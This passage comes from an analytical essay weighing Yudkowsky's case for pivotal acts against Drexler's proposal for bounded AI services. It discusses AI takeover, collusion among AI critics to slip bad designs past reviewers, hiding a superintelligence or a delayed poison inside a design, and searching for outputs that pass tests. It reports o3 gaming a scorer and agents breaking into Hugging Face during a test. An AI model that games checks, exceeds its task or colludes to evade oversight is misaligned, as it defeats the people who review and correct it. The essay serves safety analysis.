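If the ability spreads and restraint fails, somebody has to stop the remaining developers. Yudkowsky calls destroying every GPU a mild overestimate of what an AI would need to be able to do to stop anyone else from destroying the world over the following six months or three years. If it were the smallest act that works, he says, it would be the right one to choose, and he could not deny that he was recommending it. But he thinks it would be a bad choice, because the AI would have to search for hardware throughout a very complicated world, which would make the AI needlessly difficult to align.

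He doesn't name an act he would recommend. All the ones he knows of are outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public is willing to consider, and he expects them to stay there. Not naming one makes the argument harder to check, because readers have to accept his estimate of the necessary power without seeing the act it is based on.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, by asking how someone would use the method to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test. Some work only for systems that could never do anything so powerful, such as the theorem-proving oracle. Others involve a system that could do it but would no longer be easy to align.

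The claim that the first holders must act is a strategic conclusion that depends on two further assumptions. One is that nobody else can do the job, which Critch disputes. The other is that the world can be safe only if nobody builds the deadly system. Drexler hopes instead to make such a system harmless after somebody builds it. An example of either alternative, detailed enough to be credible, would refute the conclusion even if every careless developer caught up within a year.

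### Why the AI has to be dangerous

Yudkowsky says there are no weak pivotal acts. Such an act would have to meet three conditions. The AI that performs it must be weak enough to be passively safe. The act must keep every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And it must be something that people cannot already do without the AI.

This claim is empirical, and one good example would refute it. Yudkowsky's evidence is partly that people have looked for an example without finding one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they looked. He also argues that the developers who need to be stopped do not want to be, and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. To beat them, a group needs an AI that can do things its members were not close to working out themselves, and he thinks weakness would no longer make such an AI safe. He dismisses milder ideas, such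 as having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, because they would leave the other developers free to carry on.

The argument from competition is weaker if the opponents are not equally powerful. A coalition of large governments already has far more power than any AI company, but it may lack agreement or reliable means of inspection. A fairly modest AI might help with those. The most important question here about Drexler's proposal is whether bounded services could provide enough of that help.

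Yudkowsky's next claim, that an AI able to perform the act could also kill everyone, is partly conceptual and partly empirical. The conceptual part is that if a system can overcome the resistance of every other AI developer on Earth, its own developers are unlikely to be able to overpower it easily. The empirical part is about how skills generalize. Yudkowsky says that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about driving red cars works for blue cars too. He thinks the best methods for solving hard problems generalize in the same way, so they would also solve problems that people would prefer the AI to leave alone.

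A system with enormous ability at one strategically decisive task and almost none elsewhere would count against this. Some narrow systems do exist, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players and could do nothing else. But Go has a small board and fixed rules, while stopping determined people from building something takes knowledge of technology and of how those people will respond. The question is how far engineers could divide such a task among systems that each know only a small part of it.

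An AI that is not passively safe is safe only while some safety measure keeps working, but this also doesn't mean that it could kill everyone if the measure failed. A chemical plant isn't passively safe either, and its worst accident might kill thousands of people. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that any AI capable of a pivotal act is dangerous to the whole world. He compares running such an AI to running a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. If some pivotal act needed only an AI capable of a serious but survivable disaster, its operators might be able to learn from a failure and try again.

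If all these premises are true, survival depends on aligning a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky would settle for far less than perfect alignment. He says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He believes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they have to find those ideas themselves before the followers catch up, and he expects they will have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

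## Would defense by services count as a pivotal act?

Whether Drexler's defenses would count as a pivotal act depends on the definition. Under Yudkowsky's guarded definition on LessWrong, it depends only on how much the act improves humanity's long-run prospects. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines the term more narrowly, as a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one, and contrasts this with many acts by many institutions. Others imagine something narrower still, such as a company using a powerful AI to take over the world in an afternoon.

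### Six features that people run together

The popular picture of a pivotal act combines six features:

1. Large effect: the act settles a good outcome for humanity or makes one far more likely.
2. Suddenness: the world changes within days or weeks, before most people can respond.
3. Single actor: one laboratory, government or AI system decides on the act and carries it out.
4. Irreversibility: nobody can undo it afterward.
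5. Coercion: it overrides people who refuse to go along with it.
6. Reliance on a dangerous AI: it takes an AI that could kill everyone if its safety measures failed.

The guarded definition of a pivotal act includes only the large effect, as Johannes C. Mayer points out in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023). He says that creating a global institution would count if it regulated AI well enough to keep anyone from building a misaligned AGI, and that eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would also count if it somehow had the same effect.

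Most objections to pivotal acts are about the other five features. Critch worries about how other laboratories and militaries would treat a laboratory that planned to save the world on its own. Mayer says people often tell him that letting a powerful AI loose on the world is dangerous, apparently assuming that this is what "pivotal act" means. These may be good objections to particular plans, but they don't show that anyone can end the danger without an act that is pivotal in the guarded sense.

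### Six hard cases

The features come apart in practice:

| Case | Large enough effect? | Sudden? | Single actor? | Irreversible? | Coercive? | Needs a dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the world's AI chips | Only if nobody can replace them | Yes | Yes, as usually imagined | No | Yes | Yes, according to Yudkowsky |
| Uploading fifty researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not at first | Yes |
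| Chip monitoring phased in over ten years by treaty | Yes, if it reaches everyone and lasts | No | No | No | Yes, for anyone who refuses inspection | Probably not |
| A global security network switched on in one day | Yes, if it works | Yes | Possibly | Depends on who can switch it off | Yes | Disputed |
| Smallpox eradication | No | No | No | Almost | Sometimes | No |
| Slowing AI progress by 1 percent | No | No | Possibly | No | Possibly | No |

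Melting all the GPUs is the best-known example of a pivotal act, but doing it once would probably not count as one. In the discussion under Mayer's post, one commenter suggests melting them and then shutting the AI down, and another replies that people would just build more. The AI would have to keep melting GPUs until the world reached some better situation. It would also have to withstand their owners' anger, either with government support or because nobody could stop it. The same commenter adds that people must eventually be able to switch the system off, once they know how to build aligned AI, or they would lose most of what the future could offer.

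Uploading the researchers wouldn't force anyone outside to do anything at first. But if they solved alignment, somebody would still have to keep careless developers from ignoring the solution. Mayer thinks every pivotal act he knows of must eventually lead to some powerful controlling structure, though he says control could be spread among many people. As an example, he imagines an article so clear and popular that everyone who might build a misaligned AGI by accident reads it and understands how not to. Control would then depend on the readers' understanding, which would be enough only if none of them wanted to build a misaligned AGI on purpose.

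The chip treaty has almost none of the dramatic features, yet it could have a larger effect than destroying the chips once, because inspectors would still be there when somebody built a new factory. Yudkowsky might call the treaty borderline, which is how he describes a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. The treaty's effect depends on how long countries stay in it and whether developers learn to do without large numbers of chips.

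Smallpox eradication shows that gradual work by many people can produce a decisive result. Health workers in many countries eradicated the disease about a decade after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. This was not a pivotal act, since Yudkowsky doesn't count curing cancer as one, and ending smallpox did no more to settle the long-run future. The comparison is also limited because, unlike smallpox, a hostile AI could look for a way around any defense.

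Yudkowsky gives a 1 percent slowdown as one example of an act too small to be pivotal. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, the slowdown would add about 37 days. At the invented rate used earlier, two percentage points a year, those days would be worth 0.2 points.

### One plan or a hundred measures

If Drexler's services produced an AI-stable world, they would end the acute risk period, an effect as large as any on Yudkowsky's list. By definition, they would then count as a pivotal act in the guarded sense.

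Defenses that made hostile AI harmless would fit Mayer's description of a pivotal act as one that takes humanity out of the existential danger zone. But he also says that, most importantly, a pivotal act has to prevent people from building a misaligned AGI. This could seem to exclude Drexler's defenses, because they might only contain a misaligned AGI after someone had built it.

It is less clear what counts as the "act". Secure operating systems, checks on gene synthesis and warehouse inspections each look like the small contributions that Yudkowsky's definition is meant to exclude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Drexler's program had 100 measures that each raised humanity's chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points. No single measure would be pivotal, but together they would be, because they would raise the chance from 10 percent to 90 percent.

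Mayer would count the whole program as a pivotal act. One commenter dislikes the term because it suggests that a single action has to eliminate the risk. The commenter expects that if the final stage of AI development takes months or longer, people and AI systems of varying ability will reduce the risk through many actions. Mayer replies that any sequence of actions *X*, *Y*, *Z* can have one name, *ω* = [*X*, *Y*, *Z*]. For example, "upload a human" is a name for a very long sequence. He cares about whether the complete plan would save humanity with very high probability.

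This reply works, but it makes the definition easier to stretch. Someone could bundle the paper on robotic trucks with everything else that might go well and call the bundle pivotal. To exclude such papers, the definition has to require that the bundle be a plan somebody could adopt and that each part contribute something the plan needs. Drexler's four steps come close to such a plan, though he leaves open how the world would agree to carry them out.

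Measures also don't always add up as evenly as in the example. Suppose a hostile AI could cause a worldwide disaster from any one of ten regions. Guarding nine would do little good if the AI could move to the tenth. Guarding the tenth would then seem to save the world, although it would be no more important than the others and any of them could have been last. In cases like this, people can only judge the effect of the whole program.

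### The dispute over the term

Raemon, a LessWrong writer, defends the strict sense in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022). He says Yudkowsky's definition appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, in 2015, but he only started hearing people discuss it in 2020. He suspects most of them learned the term from context and never read the article. He complains that they now stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades.

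A commenter answers that such a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to use the time. Six years is enough if some other plan is sure to succeed as long as humanity survives that long. The commenter prefers acts that allow as much delay as people turn out to need, because forecasts that somebody will do something very new within a set number of years are often wrong.

Another commenter would drop the term. He says it artificially divides actions into pivotal ones and the rest, when actions can help by any amount. He also thinks it encourages people to look for heroic acts, which usually aren't what makes a complex system safe. Most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from changes throughout the plant and from layers of defense that keep one failure from causing others, although a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor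 down safely.

He adds that dividing acts into pivotal and non-pivotal leads people to divide AI systems into strong ones, which can perform pivotal acts, and weak ones, which can't. They then assume that a safety tool that works on weak systems will fail on strong ones. If strength is a matter of degree, there may be AI systems whose failures would be serious but survivable, and many separate uses of them might achieve what no single use could. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts doesn't rule this out, because it is about single acts.

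A defender of the term responds that a general rule against heroic acts gives no guidance in the exceptional situation where humanity needs a heroic act, and that people who rely on the rule too heavily in that situation die. The defender thinks AGI is so new that the lack of past pivotal acts is very weak evidence about it. The critic objects that he never claimed heroism makes no difference, only that most safety comes from other kinds of measures, which he thinks is true of AI too.

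The defender is right that the rule gives no way to tell when it doesn't apply. But always looking for a decisive act has the same fault, since it gives no way to tell when layers of protection would be enough and the decisive act is the greatest danger.

How much each protection matters depends on how the protections combine. If a failure has to get past four independent layers, and each layer misses one failure in ten, only one in 10,000 gets through. Every layer makes a large difference, as the critic expects. In the example of the ten regions, the attacker needs only one gap, so partial progress helps little. Drexler's defenses would combine both arrangements, with several layers at each site and many sites to cover. A hostile AI would also make the layers less independent than they are in a power plant, because it could search for one method that defeats all of them.

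The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Raemon accepts that humanity might not need anything all-or-nothing, but he thinks many plans that sound helpful would fail to end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them together. The critic agrees that it is worth asking what safe outcome a plan is supposed to reach. Drexler's answer is the AI-stable world, whether or not the process of getting there is called a pivotal act.

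### Wei Dai's pivotal tool

In his 2019 post *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, described several ways the arrival of advanced AI could go well. In one, an autonomous AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values. In another, people use a "pivotal tool", an oracle or an AI limited to particular tasks, to perform a decisive but limited act. The tool then stops and waits for more instructions.

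A pivotal tool performs a pivotal act, but it can also be a service in Drexler's sense because its task is bounded. The two terms are compatible because "service" describes how people limit a system's work, while "pivotal" describes what that work achieves.

Limits on an AI's time and resources don't necessarily limit the consequences of its work. Designing a weapon in a week is a bounded job, but the weapon might still kill millions of people. On his LessWrong definition page, Yudkowsky treats the central question for research on limited AI as which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did that and not certain other things. The question is hard because most interesting tasks need general cognitive abilities, and doing them safely can require a very complicated understanding of what people value. So Yudkowsky also wants to limit the AI's task, but he doubts that the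 limit would make the AI harmless.

A pivotal tool might also have to keep running. An AI that prevented people from replacing their chips would have to operate for years, like Drexler's security services, whose surveillance never ends. Operators could divide the work into daily tasks, each with a definite end, but the world's safety would then depend on the service being available and reliable every day.

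The main difference is how the work is organized. With a pivotal tool, one system does the decisive work, and its owners need a large enough lead that nobody can stop them from using it. Drexler would spread the work across many services, with people choosing among the plans.

A single government could still control many separate services and use them for a pivotal act. A commenter on *Drexler on AI Risk* imagines the United States making a large advance in AI hardware and keeping it secret. It could then develop superintelligent-level services that no other country could run, even if the software leaked. Using them to dominate the world would be risky, but if the United States accepted the risk, China could not stop it.

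### Where the two texts miss each other

In section 32.7 of his report, Drexler argues against having a superintelligent AI rule the world according to human values. In his list, Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that can carry out one limited task. A ruling AI would need the right values on every subject, and any mistake in them could last forever. An AI that only stopped others from building dangerous systems would raise some of the same worries, but its makers would not have to decide what the whole future should be like.

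Drexler's argument against an AI ruler does not show that the world can do without a powerful AI built for one task. He could have addressed this more limited idea, since Yudkowsky's definition and MIRI's plan were both public before he finished.

Yudkowsky's claim about weak AI, in turn, does not address Drexler's scenario. The claim concerns a single project racing against its equals, while Drexler is thinking of a civilization that has spent years preparing with thousands of services. A weak AI's failure in that race would not show that such a civilization would fail.

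Both arguments address whether people can limit AI systems to bounded tasks when those systems are capable of designing a worldwide defense. Drexler thinks people can, and Yudkowsky doubts it.

### What calling it pivotal leaves open

Even if services that made the world safe would count as a pivotal act, and pivotal acts take a dangerous AI, it follows that the services must be dangerous only if "pivotal act" means the same thing in both claims. If the term includes a treaty phased in over ten years, Yudkowsky has to show that the treaty needs a dangerous AI too, and his argument about one group overpowering its rivals does not show that. A gradual program with many participants might also include a dangerous AI, so Drexler's supporters would be making a similar mistake if they concluded that the services are safe because nobody would deploy them suddenly or alone.

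Drexler's program can be gradual, but only if it begins early or something slows AI development. If countries installed defenses at a steady rate over ten years and the first rogue agent appeared after six, 40 percent of the defenses would be missing. The network that switches on in one day has the same problem, because it might take ten years to build.

Drexler's defenses, like a pivotal act, ultimately depend on force. In the drone example, the authorities would seize the warehouse if milder measures failed. Any difference in coercion between the two proposals would have to be in how much force they used and who authorized it.

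People's ability to correct the program's mistakes depends on how they build it. Many institutions might share the work, in what Critch calls a pivotal process, but that depends partly on whether rivals would cooperate. The most important difference still to test is whether services can do the job without a dangerous AI. If they can't, even a slow and widely shared program would include building one, the step that Yudkowsky expects to kill everyone.

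## Must the decisive step be taken by a dangerous agent?

Ending the acute risk period requires finding a plan, checking that it is safe and carrying it out. One AI could do all of this, or people could divide the work among many AI systems, ordinary machines and themselves. Yudkowsky's claim that anything able to stop every other AI is itself dangerous may therefore be true of only some of these stages.

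### Finding a plan

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the planning stage in the first of their recorded conversations, in September 2021. Ngo suggested that AI systems could solve intellectual problems, such as how to align AI, without pursuing outcomes in the world. He thought that systems trained mainly to make predictions might lack much of the mental machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output affects the world, whatever the programmers call the task. For example, a plan affects the world when people read and follow it.

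Yudkowsky accepted that some outputs would be much safer to ask for. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People might then save the world with a fairly shallow system that had memorized a huge number of proof patterns and could search through them very deeply. He was less hopeful about science, because people have to understand and judge the answers, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and often design experiments, which means planning to cause particular effects. A system that only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall somewhere in between, but he knew of no pivotal act that required only that kind of analysis.

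A planning system might be dangerous because it has its own goals and offers people plans that serve them. A system without such goals might still produce a deadly plan, because many of the plans that would work are deadly. Suppose people ask a service how to make an AI attack impossible, and it finds 1,000 plans that would succeed. If 990 of them have fatal side effects that nobody thought to forbid, such as disabling the computers that run hospitals and water supplies, a system choosing at random would pick a fatal plan 99 percent of the time. In a conversation recounted in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker named John says people mistakenly blame the AI that decides and acts, when the problem comes from the difficulty of the search. An oracle that only printed plans would have the same problem.

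Drexler defends AI planning with the example of design engineering. He admits that an AI design system fits the usual description of a dangerous agent, since it models the world, makes plans and talks to people. But he thinks the danger looks different when the system's tasks are examined separately. If the city in the earlier example wanted a better interceptor, one component would discuss it with officials and write a rough description. Another would turn the description into technical specifications. A third would generate, simulate and score designs, and others would compare the best ones with competing designs before anyone built anything. None of these components has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler also expects developers to select against any activity outside a component's task, because it wastes resources.

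He thinks human involvement makes the designs better as well as safer, because the purpose of the work is to give people what they want. The officials could also use models that predict human approval to catch side effects they had forgotten to forbid. That would remove many of the 990 fatal plans, but the predictions might be unreliable for inventions unlike anything people had reacted to before.

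Drexler also explains how to avoid training an adviser to manipulate its clients. Let *v* be the value of a plan's results if people accept it, and *p* the chance that they do. An adviser optimized to produce results is in effect scored on *p* × *v*, so it can raise its score by making people more likely to agree. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points, and people would accept it 50 percent of the time if it were described honestly and 90 percent if the description were misleading. The honest description scores 5 and the misleading one 9. If developers score the adviser on *v* alone, both descriptions score 10, and the adviser gains nothing by misleading anyone.

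This removes one reason for deception, but somebody still has to estimate *v* for untried plans. Drexler also warns that companies competing for customers may prefer advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

### What people can check

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky says that no AI output can both save the world and be checked by people before they use it. If people could work out all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. If the plan depends on something the AI knows and they do not, they cannot foresee all of the plan's effects. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who could not tell from it why the air comes out cold.

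People can often check an answer that they could not easily have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes a few seconds. An AI's output is checkable if people have a test they can trust without trusting the AI, and if any seriously harmful output would fail that test before anyone used it. They don't have to understand how the AI found the output.

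Formally verified software comes close to this standard. Suppose the city asks a service for a program to steer its interceptors and a mathematical proof that the program will never send one outside the city limits. A proof checker, which can be a small, ordinary program, checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by the rules of logic. A false proof must break a rule somewhere, however clever its author, so the city can rely on a proof that passes even if it distrusts the service, provided the service can't interfere with the checker.

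Even with a valid proof, an interceptor could stay inside the city and crash into a school. An attacker could also exploit the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes data in neighboring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when written to would not rule this out. People still have to judge whether they have left out anything important, and a hostile AI might find what they missed.

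A new physical defense can be much harder to check. Suppose the service designs a microscopic particle that destroys viruses, and recommends spraying it throughout the city. Chemists could examine it and doctors could test it on volunteers, but a one-year trial would not reveal that it becomes poisonous after ten years. Nobody has a complete description of what the particle might do in millions of human bodies, or in soil and water, over several decades, so nobody can state the theorem that it is safe, let alone prove it.

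Tests that catch honest mistakes can also fail against deliberate deception. Suppose a trial misses only one harmful design in a million. It would almost certainly catch an engineer's accidental error. But an AI that could predict the trial's results might search through ten million harmful designs for one that passes. If the designs' chances of passing were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be

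1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000,

or more than 99.99 percent. With a correct proof checker, the chance of finding a false proof that passes is zero, no matter how long the AI searches.

Many useful outputs fall between these extremes:

| Output | How people could test it | What might get past the test |
|---|---|---|
| Steering program with a proof | Run a proof checker | Harm that the theorem or the hardware description leaves out |
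| Interceptor made of familiar parts | Calculate, inspect and fly it | Rare failures, or a flaw hidden in a complicated part |
| Draft of an inspection treaty | Ask experts and debate it publicly | A persuasive mistake, or a loophole nobody notices |
| Particle that destroys viruses | Run laboratory tests and medical trials | Slow effects, rare effects and hidden functions |

People could decide to accept only designs they understand. The city could order interceptors made of ordinary motors, batteries and nets, even if the service had a stranger design that worked better. Yudkowsky might answer that if such a defense were enough, people could build it now without AI. But they may lack time rather than ideas. Suppose the world's most important software contains 100 million lines of code and an expert can verify 1,000 lines a year. Verifying it all would take 100,000 expert-years. A service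 that finished in six months would do something people can't do today, but its whole output would be programs and proofs that they could check.

These figures are invented, but they show a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. An AI's contribution can be decisive because of the amount of work it does, even if humans could understand all of that work. His argument is much stronger for defenses that depend on new science, such as the particle. Drexler expects secure software to come first and mass-produced physical defenses last, which suggests that people would get the easily checked defenses early and then have to decide how far to trust the rest.

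### AI systems that check one another

People could also ask other AI systems to look for faults. The usual objection is that the systems might secretly cooperate against their users. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by avoiding the conditions that make collusion easy. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. It is also easier if they all know these conditions hold.

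Developers can use many systems with different training and knowledge, rewarding some for proposing plans and others for finding faults in them. They can keep each system fixed, so that it has no memory of earlier problems, and give it only the information it needs for its current task. A deceptive plan then fails if any critic detects and reports the deception.

If each critic has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a fault and reporting it, the chance that ten critics all miss it or stay silent is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. With twenty critics it falls below 0.1 percent. This is why Drexler can claim that adding untrustworthy systems may improve safety. But if all the critics have the same blind spot, or the same reason to stay silent, the chance remains 70 percent however many there are. Developers now often build both services and agents from one general-purpose model. If they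 built every critic from the same model, they would lose much of the diversity that Drexler relies on.

Yudkowsky argues that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they are capable enough. Even if developers keep the systems from exchanging messages, he thinks superintelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs a nanosystem and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks the design secretly wants paperclips. Without needing to know what the checker wants, the designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve.

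He also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the nanosystem. The checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but people can't. More generally, he expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate and exclude humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in the agreement.

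In a footnote on a similar worst case, Drexler argues that systems able to infer the existence of others like themselves would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including hostile judges and competitors. They would then recognize that collusion was risky or impossible.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly because they imagine different checkers. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer has goals for the whole universe and can expect to benefit later from a share of it. Drexler's critic is a fixed program with a bounded task, and if finding faults is its only aim, an offer of half the universe gives it no reason to approve a bad design. Yudkowsky would object that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular inner goal or verify that it has one, so a critic that behaved well in training might be a paperclip maximizer waiting for a better opportunity.

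Yudkowsky's example also requires a checker that can verify the designer's commitment, and he says a human-level intelligence could not do this. Drexler's method might therefore work for systems that are well above human level at engineering but cannot yet make such agreements. Neither says where that limit lies.

### Carrying out the plan

Having people build an AI's design doesn't make the design safe if they can't predict what it will do. If the particle contained a hidden function, it would work the same way whether a robot or a city employee sprayed it. Human control at this stage helps most when a plan consists of steps that people understand and can stop. In the warehouse example, a service could calculate how many drones the occupants might make, while human officials decided whether to send an inspector or seize the building.

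The earlier argument, that an AI able to defeat rival developers could also defeat its own developers, applies mainly to this stage. A commenter on Yudkowsky's list adds that such an AI could take control of the data center it runs in.

This argument works well for an AI that breaks into rival laboratories' computers, because its developers' computers are probably similar. It applies less well to defenses, since an interceptor can't use its ability to bring down a drone to take over a data center. A government that used AI to locate an illegal laboratory could send police to close it, so the AI wouldn't need to be able to overcome the laboratory's resistance. But if the laboratory already had a superintelligent agent defending it, the police might need much more help.

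Some defenses also have to act faster than people can decide. An official could not approve every interceptor launch during an attack by 2,000 drones. Drexler would leave the tactics to AI and the strategy to people, as in his military example. He mentions American nuclear strategy, which people planned and revised over decades even though it provides for a swift counterattack. The city could likewise decide in advance what its interceptors may shoot at. The interceptors would then need to act quickly, but not to plan anything beyond the fight. A mistake in their instructions could still kill people before anyone could intervene.

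### Strong enough to help, too weak to deceive

In another discussion of Yudkowsky's list, a commenter suggests that there should be a useful range of ability between AI too weak to help and AI too strong to contain. People could ask a language model for an alignment textbook as good as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could write in twenty years, then have experts check it. They could also reset the model, ask it for more textbooks, and compare the proofs. The commenter argues that an AI that improved evenly at everything would surpass people at mathematics long before it could fool them, because humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics.

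Others reply that many people fall for obvious tricks every day. One thinks persuading the operators to release an AI would be much easier than solving alignment. Another points out that the textbook would have to describe an AI that attackers couldn't subvert, and doubts that a system could understand security so well without becoming extremely good at deception. The original commenter answers that people can be experts in the mathematics of security without having the social knowledge to deceive anyone.

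The useful range exists only if *u* < *d*, where *u* is the ability a system needs to do the job and *d* is the ability it needs to get a harmful output past the checks. Better checks raise *d*. If a machine can check an output completely, *d* is effectively unlimited, because no amount of ability makes a false proof valid. For the virus-destroying particle, *d* might be lower than *u*, since a system that understood the human body well enough to design the particle might also know how to hide a delayed poison in it. So the range may be wide for software and may not exist for some physical defenses.

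In their dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how wide this range is. Ngo argued that evolution had trained humans very little for science and a great deal for seeking power, so developers could probably train an AI to be much better at science than at taking over the world. He later observed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI systems had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need. Yudkowsky agreed that science might be easier for an AI to learn than world domination, but he thought Ngo overestimated the distance between the two because Ngo didn't see how much they have in common. Yudkowsky would probably trust a system trained only on subjects like mathematics if it were about as intelligent as a village idiot, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

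Ngo also suggested training a system only on tasks lasting hours or days, so that it would lose track of what it was doing over weeks or months. Yudkowsky considered limits like this worthwhile but not sufficient. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text), could handle about 4,000. A system trained on one-day tasks might be able to pursue a plan for ten days, so its developers would have to test for this.

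### Keeping the services bounded

Ngo had already raised a different objection to Drexler's approach in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. He argued that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He was sympathetic to the prediction that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that the model would still fit when AI became much more powerful.

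Some tasks are hard to divide among services. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He could not see how to split this between one service that understood ideas and another that wrote essays. He also noted that systems that learned a whole task were already outperforming systems that people had divided into parts, because people don't know what the best parts are.

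Even if every task could be divided, something would still have to choose and combine the services for each new job. Ngo calls this an overseer. A good one would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability, and enough time to carry out complicated plans. If it pursued its own goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. Their disagreement would then be about how well such an arrangement could compete.

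Drexler describes coordination as a set of bounded tasks, such as asking users what they want, choosing suitable systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality. Defenders with a large lead could also tolerate some inefficiency. In the earlier example, their services worked five times as fast as the rogue agent, so they would still be 2.5 times as fast if dividing the work halved their speed. Rival states of similar strength would have no such margin, and each might be tempted to let one powerful agent manage everything.

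Companies would face a similar temptation. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice or on how other AI systems carry it out. The company has little reason to keep the executive, so it combines the systems and tells them to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler himself warns that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Suppose one service keeps a company's computers running, another buys more computing power when demand rises, and a third answers public criticism. Together they might make the company's AI systems steadily larger and harder to shut down, although none has that task. Drexler argues that such a tendency is not the same as a will, since an economy, for example, can accumulate resources without wanting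 anything. But the systems might be just as hard to shut down either way. He wants researchers to study both how to build stable, transparent services and how agent-like behavior might emerge from them. He thinks open-ended agents that people build on purpose, for example to make as much money as possible, are a particularly difficult problem.

Recent tests show that a bounded task doesn't necessarily limit the methods a general-purpose model tries. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write faster code, instead found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

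In both cases the task had a definite end, and neither report describes an AI trying to take over the world. That fits Drexler's view that a capable system need not have unlimited ambitions. But the hacking agents did real damage outside their task while pursuing a small goal, so a service needs firm limits on its actions as well as on its assignment. Both cases also bear on his plan to have machines check other machines' work, because even a perfect proof checker gives no protection if the service can alter the checker or replace the program after it has passed.

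## One irreversible step or many correctable ones

A pivotal act that went badly wrong might leave nobody to learn from it. Supporters of gradual defense hope that most of its mistakes would be like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was real, but people found out and could change how they ran the next test.

A step is correctable if people would notice an error in it, survive the error and be able to undo it. When noticing the error takes *n* years, undoing it takes *u* more, and the harm becomes permanent after *k* years, the step is correctable only if *n* + *u* < *k*. This condition doesn't depend on how many steps a program has, so a program can be gradual without being correctable.

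Suppose a city of 100 districts sprays one district a month with the virus-destroying particle from the earlier example, which turns out to become poisonous after ten years. The city would finish spraying in a little over eight years, before anyone fell ill. A sudden step can also be correctable. Engineers might send a faulty update to every interceptor within an hour, see them all shut down that afternoon and restore the old software overnight. The city would be unharmed as long as nobody attacked in the meantime.

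Going slowly helps only if errors show up before people take the next steps. The city could have sprayed one district and waited eleven years before spraying the others, but a rogue AI agent might appear during a wait that long. Software patches are easier to correct, because a bad one often causes trouble within days and the old version still exists. Other errors are hard to undo for political reasons, such as when a defense gives the people running it enough power to keep it in place.

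### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI at a level of intelligence where an unaligned system would kill everyone. His examples include an AI that can build nanotechnology and is allowed to, and one that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. An AI powerful enough to destroy the world's GPUs would be at this level, so using it for a pivotal act would be a critical try even if everything went well.

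Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. He also thinks that if people could go back four years and try again each time an AGI destroyed everything, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. But he thinks that having only one try or having a deadline would be very dangerous on its own, and he expects people to face both.

Drexler argues that large failures rarely come before small ones. Low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. AI systems misread handwritten digits before later systems misidentified photographs, and self-driving cars made their mistakes later still. Drexler expects developers to have seen several generations of surprising abilities by the time they build anything very dangerous, so even an enormous new surprise would not be so unexpected. Developers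 test for failures because they want reliable products, and they explore unexpected abilities because those may be useful.

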